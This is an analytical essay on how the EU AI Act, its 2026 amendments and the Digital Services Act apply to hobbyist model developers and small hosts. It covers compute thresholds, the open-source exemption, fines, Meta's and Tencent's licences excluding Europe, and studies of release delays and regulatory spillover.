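Under Article 2, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the Act, wherever they are based. The Act reaches further for AI systems, which are roughly models plus whatever lets people use them, such as a chat page. It also covers foreign providers and professional users of these systems if people in the EU use the output. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording.

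Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines include no test of whether the developer was targeting Europeans. EU product law has such a test for goods sold online, and a developer could try to rely on it, but it is unclear whether it would help with a free download.

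A hobbyist has a better argument that uploading a model is not a "commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, says this depends on the case, including how regularly someone supplies a product and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, adds that another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does not treat free software as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it. The Hugging Face guide concludes that the AI Act is unlikely to cover individual hobbyists, but calls the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". Someone who uploads a new model every week and takes sponsorship would have a weaker case than someone who has uploaded a single model.

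### Who counts as the provider

The Act puts its duties for models on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under their own name. If a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider. Of the three million models it stores, Hugging Face is therefore the provider of only those it trains and releases itself. The Act's definition of a distributor mentions AI systems but not models, so a site that only stores weights does not seem to be a distributor either.

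A host that runs models for customers is more exposed, because it may be the provider of the chatbot or image generator it has built around them. According to the guidelines, it also becomes the provider of a model it did not train if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, as some licences do, and the host then offers a system containing the model in the EU. A small host in this position would have to document training it knows little about.

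The Commission treats people who fine-tune another developer's model as providers only if they change it significantly. It measures this mainly by how much computing power they used to make the change.

### The compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, and the Commission's guidelines add a numerical threshold. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴ operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

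The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

For modifications, the threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels. It does not explain whether several small rounds of fine-tuning count together, and the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total.

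### The duties and the open-source exemption

The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53:

- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give information about the model to developers who want to build it into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who opt out of data mining
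- publish a summary of the training data, using the Commission's template

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before releasing the model. The GDPR imposes a similar duty. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. A volunteer developer is therefore unlikely to find a representative who will work for free.

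Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties and do not need a representative, unless their model poses systemic risk. Osborne (2025) warns in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European branch, that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". Developers still have to adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

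To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for using the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to ask permission, but the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Many uploads would fail because they have no clear licence. A study cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 37.8 percent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form.

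The developer must also not make money from access to the model. Charging for downloads breaks this condition, and so does offering the model only on the developer's own site if that site shows paid advertisements. The Commission treats collecting personal data in much the same way, unless the developer needs the data only for security. A developer who requires a name and email address before download could lose the exemption without earning anything. Developers may still sell optional support.

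Under the guidelines, checks on users must also not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. If a developer excluded Britain from a licence to avoid the Online Safety Act, the licence might no longer count as open-source in the EU. The guidelines do not cover this case, but excluding a whole country is hard to reconcile with their requirement that anyone can obtain the model.

### Fines for models and for systems

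The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and give the provider a chance to respond. It can also demand documents, ask for access to the model, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

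The Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies that break the rules for AI systems, but not for those that break the rules for models. Under Article 99, a small or medium-sized company's maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers model providers, has no such rule. A company with an annual turnover of €200,000 could therefore owe at most €6,000 for failing to mark its image generator's output as artificial. For failing to publish a summary of the content used to train its model, it could owe up to €15 million, which is 75 times its annual turnover.

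The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it could not justify fining a small developer anything near €15 million for a missing summary. Like Ofcom, it would also struggle to collect a fine from an American with no European assets. But if the Commission asked such a developer to withdraw a model and got no answer, it could ask the repository to remove it. A repository with European staff and customers would have good reason to cooperate, and the developer would lose the main place where people find the model.

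### The amendments of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 or 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act, notes that the amendments did not roll back any rule already in force. The duties of general-purpose model providers and the exemption for open-source developers therefore remain.

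The amendments also added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by offering a system built to make such material, or a general system that foreseeably produces it without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The prohibitions also apply to free and open-source systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies it is again the lower amount.

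A small host with an unfiltered image generator now has a stronger reason to block EU users than the documentation duties gave it. To keep serving them, it would have to build filters that reliably stop people from making fake nudes, which is harder than writing a summary. The prohibitions apply to systems, so they are less of a threat to someone who only stores weights. A weights file that reproduces an actress's face is not a system until someone combines it with image-generation software.

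### A hobbyist's fine-tuned model

Suppose the Ohio developer downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The developer fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of recipes and uploads the result to Hugging Face for free under a standard open-source licence. These figures are invented but fairly typical.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

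- Original model: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The original model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and is probably a general-purpose model. But the developer would have to do 50,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold at which modifying a model makes someone a provider. Under the Commission's test, they are therefore not a provider and need no copyright policy, training summary or representative, whether or not the upload was a commercial activity.

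Orrick questions this result. Under the Blue Guide, a company that sells a product under its own name can take on the manufacturer's responsibilities, and Orrick thinks the same could apply to someone who releases a modified model under their own name. Nearly everyone on Hugging Face does that. But the Commission wrote that a modifier becomes the provider "only if" the model changes significantly. It also said that few modifications currently qualify, which would make no sense if a new name were enough. Even if Orrick were right, the open-source exemption would mean the developer needed only a copyright policy and a training-data summary covering just the recipes.

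A developer who is not a provider has no duties to be exempt from, so charging $5 a download would make no difference, even though the developer could no longer call the upload an occasional hobby and would lose the open-source exemption. Releasing the model for non-commercial use only would make no difference either, for the same reason. The developer must still follow the original model's licence, which might not allow them to charge for the model or limit it to non-commercial use.

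To pass the threshold, the developer would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. This would cost about $330,000 if a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, whereas the recipe model cost about $7. A developer who passes the threshold becomes the provider of the new model if the release is a commercial activity, but their duties cover only the modification and the data they used for it.

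Price and licence matter once the developer has passed that threshold, as the table shows.

| What the developer does | Provider of the new model? | Duties for the modification | EU representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little compute, free, open licence | No | None | No |
| Little compute, paid downloads | No | None | No |
| Little compute, non-commercial licence | No | None | No |
| Over a third, free, open licence | Yes, if a commercial activity | Copyright policy and training summary | No |
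| Over a third, paid downloads | Yes | All four | Yes |
| Over a third, non-commercial licence | Yes, if a commercial activity | All four | Yes |

The last row is awkward for universities and charities. A developer may prohibit commercial use to keep the project non-commercial, but if a regulator still considers the release commercial, that licence doubles the number of duties the developer has.

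Adding a demonstration page would make other rules apply even to the $7 model. A model with a chat box is an AI system, and Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Osborne stresses that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. A hobbyist can still argue that the page is not a commercial activity, or publish only the weights.

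### Whether research releases are exempt

Many people who publish models are researchers, and the Act does not apply to a model developed and "put into service" only for scientific research. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, this exempts academics who release a model mainly as a scientific artefact.

Wernick and Meding (2026) disagree in *Position*. They point out that the exemption refers to putting a model into service, which means using it in-house or supplying it directly to a user such as a research partner, but not to placing it on the market. Uploading a model can count as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. A university group could therefore be exempt while it trains and studies a model, then lose the exemption when it publishes the weights with its paper, as the main machine-learning conferences encourage.

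The strongest objection is that a university is not engaged in commercial activity. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities, so "commercial" must include professional work that makes no profit. They add that the Act excludes people who use AI systems for personal, non-professional activity, but has no similar exclusion for providers. Their reading of the research exemption is persuasive because it follows the wording closely, but their reading of "commercial" is weaker because the Blue Guide ties commercial activity to a business context, which a paper's accompanying files often lack.

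Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely target for enforcement. They are more worried that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from releasing models. They give no examples, though unreleased models would be hard to find. The Act can also affect researchers it does not cover, because the ethics rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning require compliance with it.

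Researchers can lower the risk by releasing weights without a demonstration page, or by stating that the model is only for research. Wernick and Meding warn that a research-only restriction would disqualify a general-purpose model from the open-source exemption. The restriction could therefore help a group outside the Act's scope but harm one within it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of hosts

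The AI Act puts the duties for a model on the uploader. The repository's own duties come mostly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. The DSA covers foreign services that target people in the EU or have a significant number of users there relative to its population. It applies only to services normally provided for remuneration, which can include advertising, so it may not cover a hobbyist's free site without ads.

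A host is not liable for illegal material that its users upload until it knows about it, and then it must act quickly. The AI Act leaves this protection in place. But the DSA requires every host it covers, whatever its size, to:

- give authorities and users a way to contact it
- explain its moderation rules
- let people report illegal material
- give uploaders reasons when it removes something
- appoint a legal representative in the EU if it has no establishment there

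The DSA's duty to appoint a representative offsets part of the relief that the AI Act gives open-source developers. Someone in Ohio who runs a small, ad-funded repository may not need a representative for a model they release but could still need one for the site. Regulators can hold the representative liable if the host breaks the DSA, so hiring one is unlikely to be cheap.

Small hosts, those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, do not have to publish yearly moderation reports. Those that make users' uploads public are also exempt from most of the extra duties for online platforms, such as running an internal appeals system. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, with no fixed sum as an alternative, so a host with a turnover of €100,000 could be fined at most €6,000, far less than the maximum under the Online Safety Act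 or Article 101.

Hugging Face is too large for any of this relief. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a news report that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite. Hugging Face can afford staff to judge whether a reported model is illegal. A small repository may find it safer to delete the model, even if the report is wrong, because it loses almost nothing by doing so.

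### What uploaders have written about the Act

The best evidence of how Hugging Face's users have responded to the EU AI Act comes from Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. They collected public repositories, including models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted apps), created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. They then searched about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each upload), a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (records of changes) for the Act's name, abbreviation or number.

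Two of the researchers read every match and removed the false ones. Many of these came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language. This left 1,394 cards (about one in 3,000), 41 discussions and 132 commits.

| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims compliance or assigns responsibility | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Explains the Act or uses it as data | 137 | 7 | 34 |
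| Offers a compliance tool | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Alleges a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Claims the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Most of the cards in the largest group contain only a sentence or a short paragraph. Some uploaders state that their model complies, and others tell European users that compliance is the users' responsibility. Few explain what they did to comply. Such statements take almost no effort to add, so they are weak evidence that the Act has changed how anyone trains or documents models.

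Only nine cards include a claim that the Act does not apply. Some of their owners argue that their model is not general-purpose, and one wrongly attributes a threshold of 10²³ operations to the Act itself. Most hobbyists who fine-tune a model could make a better argument from the one-third rule. They may not know about the rule, or may see no reason to mention a law that does not affect them.

One person opened ten of the 15 discussions alleging violations, so they are not a sign of widespread policing by users. Other users reported that person for spam in three of the ten. Four of the other five discussions concerned licences or copyright, including a complaint that a repository had no licence.

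Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that compliance documentation on Hugging Face is insufficient, and want the platform to provide templates and automatic checks. Templates would help small developers. However, the count does not show how many uploaders are breaking the law, because many have no duty to provide this documentation and some may have published a training summary without naming the Act.

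The count is even weaker evidence about withdrawal, because the researchers searched for mentions of the Act, not removals. They could not search repositories that owners had deleted, made private or put behind an access form. The study would therefore miss any developer who removed a model, or never uploaded it, because of the Act. They also searched only English text, so they could have missed explanations written in German or French.

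Counting removals would not measure the Act's effect either, because people remove models for many reasons, including tidying up old experiments. The researchers could not retrieve the change history of about 66,000 of the three million model repositories, because the owners had deleted or restricted them. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare removals before and after August 2026 and ask the owners why they removed their models.

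### The deprecation of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

One of the 41 discussions links a withdrawal to the Act. It contains the announcement that Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 were deprecated, partly to prepare for requirements in 2026. Deprecating a model means ending support for it and discouraging its use.

The timing makes the Act a less convincing explanation. Stability AI released both models in 2022, so it had until August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models. It may have wanted to comply early, or had in mind the rules on marking AI-generated images, which took effect in August 2026. But the models were also old, and Stability AI had newer ones to offer, so it lost little by deprecating them. Even a small compliance cost could have been enough reason to do so.

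Stability AI is also a company with investors and commercial customers, and had to consider its whole range of models. A hobbyist with one fine-tuned model has much less to gain from removing it, since the Act probably requires nothing of them. The announcement is better evidence that companies may retire old models before a deadline than that small uploaders are leaving Hugging Face.

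## Meta and Tencent: open models licensed to exclude Europe

Stability AI retired two old models partly because of the AI Act. Meta and Tencent, the Chinese company that develops the Hunyuan models, kept new models online but denied people in Europe the right to use them. Both could have afforded to comply. A small developer may still be tempted to follow them, because a licence exclusion is the easiest form of withdrawal. It takes one paragraph, which the developer can copy from another licence.

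### Meta's exclusion of EU developers

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 but withheld the multimodal models, which accepted images as well as text, and only those, from the EU. The exclusion is in the acceptable use policy, which the *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes part of the agreement. Meta repeated it for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the right to use and distribute multimodal models does not extend to "an individual domiciled in" the EU, or to a company with its "principal place of business" there. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains one of these models.

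The exclusion therefore depends on where a person or company is based rather than where they use the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives some examples. An American company can have staff in its Paris office work on the models, but staff domiciled in the EU can't use the models for their own projects. The company can also sell the resulting product in Europe. The American subsidiary of a European company can build with the models as long as its European affiliates take no part in development or distribution.

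These terms restricted European developers much more than European consumers. A start-up in Berlin could not build on Llama 4 but could buy a product that an American competitor had built on it.

In addition to the licence exclusion, Meta geoblocked downloads of its multimodal Llama 3.2 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes a notice on the models' pages that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

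Some Europeans were unsure whether the exclusion covered the model they wanted. Meta included the exclusion in its policy for Llama 3.3, although the 70-billion-parameter model released under that name handled only text. On the model's page, the user ptrdvn asked whether people in the EU could use it, in a post titled *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* Meta's account replied that the model was text only. A more cautious developer might have chosen another model without asking.

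### Tencent's exclusion of three territories

Tencent's exclusion is broader. Tencent's (2025) licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator released that September, opens with a notice that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent defines the rest of the world as the "Territory" and grants rights only there. Nobody may use, modify or distribute the model, or use or display its output, outside the Territory.

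Tencent's license exempts people who receive the model inside a finished product only from its conditions on distribution, so they still may not use the model in Europe. The table shows how this differs from Meta's terms.

| Situation | Llama 4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in Berlin builds on the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| A developer in London builds on the weights | Allowed | Excluded |
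| An American company's Paris office works on the weights | Allowed | Excluded |
| An American company sells a product containing the model in France | Allowed | Excluded |
| A person in France uses that product | Allowed | Excluded |
| A company in Ohio displays the model's output in France | Allowed | Excluded |

The last row is hard to reconcile with ordinary internet use. A person in Ohio who posts a picture from Hunyuan Image 3.0 on a public website is displaying it in France as soon as somebody there opens the page. In the same licence, Tencent claims no rights in the pictures users generate, so to stop someone from displaying one, it would probably have to rely on the agreement rather than on ownership.

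Tencent had already excluded the same three territories from its video generator, HunyuanVideo, in December 2024, and did so again for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in January 2025 (Tencent, 2025). A user in the EU asked whether they could post HunyuanVideo clips on YouTube or sell them, having heard a rumour that somebody had taken down a video over the licence (Arunderan, in *Hunyuan License?*). The terms Tencent later wrote for Hunyuan Image 3.0 would forbid both. But a user in the EU could reply that an agreement that does not apply there cannot restrict them. Tencent would then have to argue that copying the model without a licence infringed its copyright.

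Unlike Meta, Tencent does not seem to have blocked downloads. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists the weights of Hunyuan-7B, a text model under Tencent's community licence, as available on Hugging Face. The index mentions no restriction, though this doesn't prove that the download works from every European country.

Tencent gives no reason for the exclusion in the licence. The EU's AI Act cannot explain all of it, because the licence also excludes the UK and South Korea, where the Act does not apply. All three territories have data-protection laws that a developer of image or video models might want to avoid.

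### What the companies released in 2026

Both companies have since released models without these exclusions. Tencent published a preview of Hy3, a large language model, with geographical restrictions in April 2026, then released the full model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone in any country use it. Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, dates the full release to 6 July. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* calls the change a significant reversal and reports that the restrictions had hindered adoption. Tencent has even named a South Korean company, Cafe24, as a partner in making Hy3 available.

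The new licence covers only Hy3. Hunyuan Image 3.0 and the earlier video and 3D models remain under their original terms, and those are the kinds of model an image-sharing site is most likely to host.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A much larger multimodal model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October under Meta's own licence. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) criticises that licence for including almost every kind of restriction he has seen on open models. He lists a duty to display "Built with Muse", a separate licence for companies with revenue above $20 million a month, and an acceptable use policy, but not an exclusion of Europe.

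Meta's choice of partners also suggests that it has dropped the exclusion. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) lists Nebius among the platforms offering the model to developers. Nebius is Dutch (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*), and under the Llama 4 terms a company based in the Netherlands would have had no right to serve a multimodal model.

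Meta also supplied a closed model, the original Muse Spark, in the EU in April. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names its Irish subsidiary as the provider, so Meta was publishing the kind of summary the AI Act requires. It had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on these duties, but the refusal did not lead it to withdraw its models.

The timing suggests that fear of the AI Act was not the main reason for the exclusions. Tencent dropped its restrictions less than a month before the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers, and Meta released both open models after that date. If the Act had been their main concern, the companies should have become more cautious as enforcement approached. They may have decided by then that the burden of complying was acceptable, or that losing European developers to competitors was worse.

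### GovAI's study of delayed releases

The best data on why large developers hold models back from Europe come from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

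These figures add up to 68 cases, which suggests that the researchers counted a model twice if it was held back from both places. They attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation. Another nine had a different main reason, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models, which fits Meta's decision to withhold only its multimodal Llama models. Data protection may also explain why Meta excluded the EU but not the UK, although their laws on it are broadly similar. The study attributes the difference between the two to more aggressive enforcement in the EU, and to European regulators taking longer to clarify how the rules apply to language models.

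The researchers used public sources to assign the most likely main cause of each delay, and they call the results tentative. Often the only public evidence is the company's own explanation, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that its product was not ready. Meta had a further reason to blame regulators because it was campaigning against European AI rules. Constantin recalls that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path. The exact count of 56 is therefore less reliable than the broader pattern. Delays were more common for image and audio models than for text models, and more common in the EU than in the UK, roughly as one would expect if data protection mattered.

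The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. This is weak evidence about the Act's effect, because when the data ended in May 2026, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. A company that expected fines might have acted in advance, but the data would not show the response of a company that waited for the first penalties.

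Delays and non-releases generally became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies released all their publicly available models in the EU and UK without delay. The researchers suggest that the companies had built up their compliance departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had made the rules clearer. Clearer rules could also help hobbyists, but they are unlikely to have compliance staff.

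Even when the companies held models back, the headline figures often overstate how much Europeans lost. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on a widely used index of AI capabilities. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's chat website there 71 days late, but European developers could already use the model through Anthropic's API. According to the study, American national-security policy may be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation in 2026, after US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

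### Whether an exclusion avoids the AI Act

A licence permits uses of a model that the owner's rights might otherwise forbid, and an exclusion withholds that permission from some people. The exclusion does not stop the file from working in Europe, and the developer can do little about unlicensed copies except ask a platform to remove them or sue. How far copyright protects model weights is unsettled, so a developer who sues might lose.

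Excluding Europe in the license may help a developer avoid European law even if some Europeans use the model. The developer can show a regulator the license as proof that they never offered the model in Europe.

The Commission's guidelines partly support this approach. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU, responsibility for the model falls on whoever builds it into a system offered there. But the guidelines also count uploading a model for direct download in the EU as placing it on the market. Both passages fit a developer who bans European use in the licence but still lets people in Europe download the model.

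The safest course would be to exclude the EU completely in the license and block downloads there, but neither company seems to have done both. Meta blocked downloads but let American companies sell products containing its models to Europeans, which makes it hard to argue that it kept the models off the EU market. Tencent prohibited such products but apparently left the weights available.

Excluding Europe from a licence is even less useful against data-protection claims about training, because the model still contains any personal data it memorised, much as Clearview AI's database still contains people's faces.

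A developer who relies on an exclusion also risks losing the AI Act's open-source exemption, because a licence that shuts out 27 countries is not open to everyone. The exemption matters only if the Commission rejects the exclusion, since otherwise the developer has no duties. Without the exemption, the developer owes the full set of duties instead of only the copyright policy and training summary.

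Suppose those two duties cost a small developer $5,000 and the full set costs $20,000 (both figures are invented). The expected cost of an exclusion is then $20,000 times the chance that the Commission rejects it, so the exclusion saves money only if that chance is below 25 percent. The developer also gives up European users and contributors, which would lower the threshold further.

Most people who fine-tune a model are not providers under the Act, so excluding Europe would save them nothing under the rules for models.

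Meta can treat the exemption as a minor matter, because a company that already writes training summaries for its closed models can write one more for an open model. Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, since its licence requires large companies to get separate permission. Constantin, however, presents Meta's policy of opening only its weaker models as a good fit for the exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk.

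### How the exclusions reach small developers and hosts

Nobody seems to have counted how many small developers have excluded Europe from their own licences. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face only for mentions of the AI Act. Meta's exclusion doesn't mention the Act, so their search would have missed a developer who copied Meta's wording.

A search for the wording itself would have the opposite problem, because anyone who fine-tunes a multimodal Llama model and publishes the result has to pass on Meta's terms. At least one third-party upload includes Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 in full, with the EU exclusion, though the uploader may have had no opinion about European law. A useful count would have to leave out every model derived from Llama or Hunyuan and look only at exclusions that small developers had added themselves.

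Inherited exclusions can still affect Europeans. If a hobbyist in Ohio fine-tunes Llama 4 to describe photographs of birds, a birdwatcher in Spain has no right to build on that model, even if the hobbyist wants to allow it.

A small host that stores such models has to work out whether it may offer them in Europe. Meta expects other sites to carry its models, and its FAQ includes the example of a developer whose online library offers some Llama 3.2 models for download. The only step Meta describes is adding a file with a copyright notice. It does not tell the library to block Europeans. But a library based in the EU has no right to distribute the multimodal versions.

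Tencent's terms are much stricter. Suppose the Ohio developer's repository stores a copy of Hunyuan Image 3.0. The developer may distribute it only inside the Territory, which excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, so a single download from London would breach the licence. To comply, the developer would have to block downloads from those places, give every recipient the licence, and write Tencent's restrictions on use into the repository's own terms.

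Tencent can end the licence after a breach, and the host must then delete the model. The host also agrees to defend Tencent against any third-party claim arising from the host's use or distribution of the model, and to accept the jurisdiction of Hong Kong's courts. If a French photographer sued Tencent over a copy that the Ohio repository had supplied, Tencent could try to make the repository pay. That debt might be easier to collect than a British fine, because American courts are generally more willing to enforce foreign judgments in private disputes than foreign penalties.

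Tencent is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over a few downloads. Lambert expects many people to ignore Meta's latest licence, which no court has tested, and Meta to act only against egregious violations. Other people store copies of Tencent's models, and one upload on Hugging Face reproduces Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025) for Hunyuan 3D 2.0. This suggests that the uploader was trying to follow the terms, but it doesn't show whether they restricted downloads by country. One example also can't establish how many hosts comply or whether any have removed a model.

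A host that runs a model for Europeans when its licence excludes the EU could also become the model's provider under the AI Act. The Ohio developer would take that risk by offering Hunyuan Image 3.0 to Europeans as an online image generator, and the open-source exemption would not help because Tencent's licence is not open. The risk is lower with Llama 4 because Meta allows American companies to serve Europeans and so has not clearly excluded the EU.

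A host in this position has good reason to geoblock the EU, even if it would otherwise have accepted the risk of liability under European law. One large developer's licence could lead many small hosts to do the same without any regulator contacting them. They could instead replace the model with one under an ordinary open-source licence. This is now easy for text, because Hy3 and Muse Glimmer are available under Apache 2.0, but a site built around Tencent's image or video models may not find a substitute its users like as much.

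## The dispute over regulatory spillover, and proposals to keep small hosts available

Regulatory spillover is the effect of one jurisdiction's rule on people or services elsewhere. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, responded to one European rule by changing its product for everyone. Meta and Tencent instead excluded Europe from some of their licences. Lawyers, researchers and regulators disagree about how common spillover is, and about whether a rule that applies abroad harms small hosts more than it helps residents of the jurisdiction that made it.

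### One version for the whole world

The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 embed a watermark in the text they generate wherever Anthropic offers them, including outside the EU.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that multinationals would offer some EU-compliant products outside the EU. They thought this more likely for transparency, record-keeping and risk management than for regional products such as credit scoring.

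Anthropic applied the watermark globally because it did not yet have a reliable way to limit it by region, according to *Anthropic to add text watermarks to future Claude models* (Mitchell, 2026). The company might therefore limit the watermark to Europe once it can, especially since the announcement angered developers who disliked a watermark that affects word choice.

Anthropic also has European customers to keep and controls the servers its models run on, whereas someone who gives weights away lacks that incentive and that control. Small hosts are more likely to inherit European standards from their suppliers. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Commission encourages model developers to build in marking, although the legal duty falls on whoever provides the finished system. If the developer of an open model did so, hosts running it would get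 the marking without having to design it.

### Does broad reach favour large companies?

Slaughter and May also makes the best case that the Act reaches too far. Because the Act applies based on where a system's output is used, a single AI-generated picture made in the United States and shared on European social media could bring the system's provider under the rules. The firm calls this an "open-ended risk" for foreign providers, including small ones that cannot afford compliance work.

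The Commission has tried to limit the problem by saying in its transparency guidelines that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use should not by itself trigger the duties. But a provider still has to show that the use was unauthorised, and other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. A large company can add technical restrictions and pay someone to defend them, but a hobbyist with an image generator will probably block users in Europe instead.

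*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a paper on loopholes in the Act, cites estimates that bringing some systems and models into compliance costs up to €400,000, or 17 percent of development costs. But the recipe model from Ohio probably has no obligations under the rules for models, so its developer's main expense is determining whether those rules apply.

It is also unclear how much large companies gain. After the GDPR, the shift towards large suppliers faded within the year, but the Hamster Forum's sister site permanently lost its members to Discord. Nobody has measured whether users of small model hosts move to large ones, though some probably do.

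### The case that offshore developers can ignore the Act

In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) thinks the EU's problem is that it can't enforce its rules. In his account, the Brussels effect depends on a commercial relationship that free downloads lack. An offshore developer may have no European assets to seize or revenue to lose, and cannot recall copies that others have made. He expects such developers to ignore fines, as Clearview AI has.

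He also reports that 97 percent of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88 percent are available in the EU, but only 12 percent disclose basic information about their training data. He wrote in April 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone, so these figures are weak evidence of how developers behave under threat of a penalty.

His argument fits the Ohio developer well, and 4chan's experience supports it. It fits his own examples less well. He names Qwen as beyond the EU's reach, but its developer, Alibaba, sells goods and cloud services in Europe. He also underrates the Commission's ability to act through the repositories.

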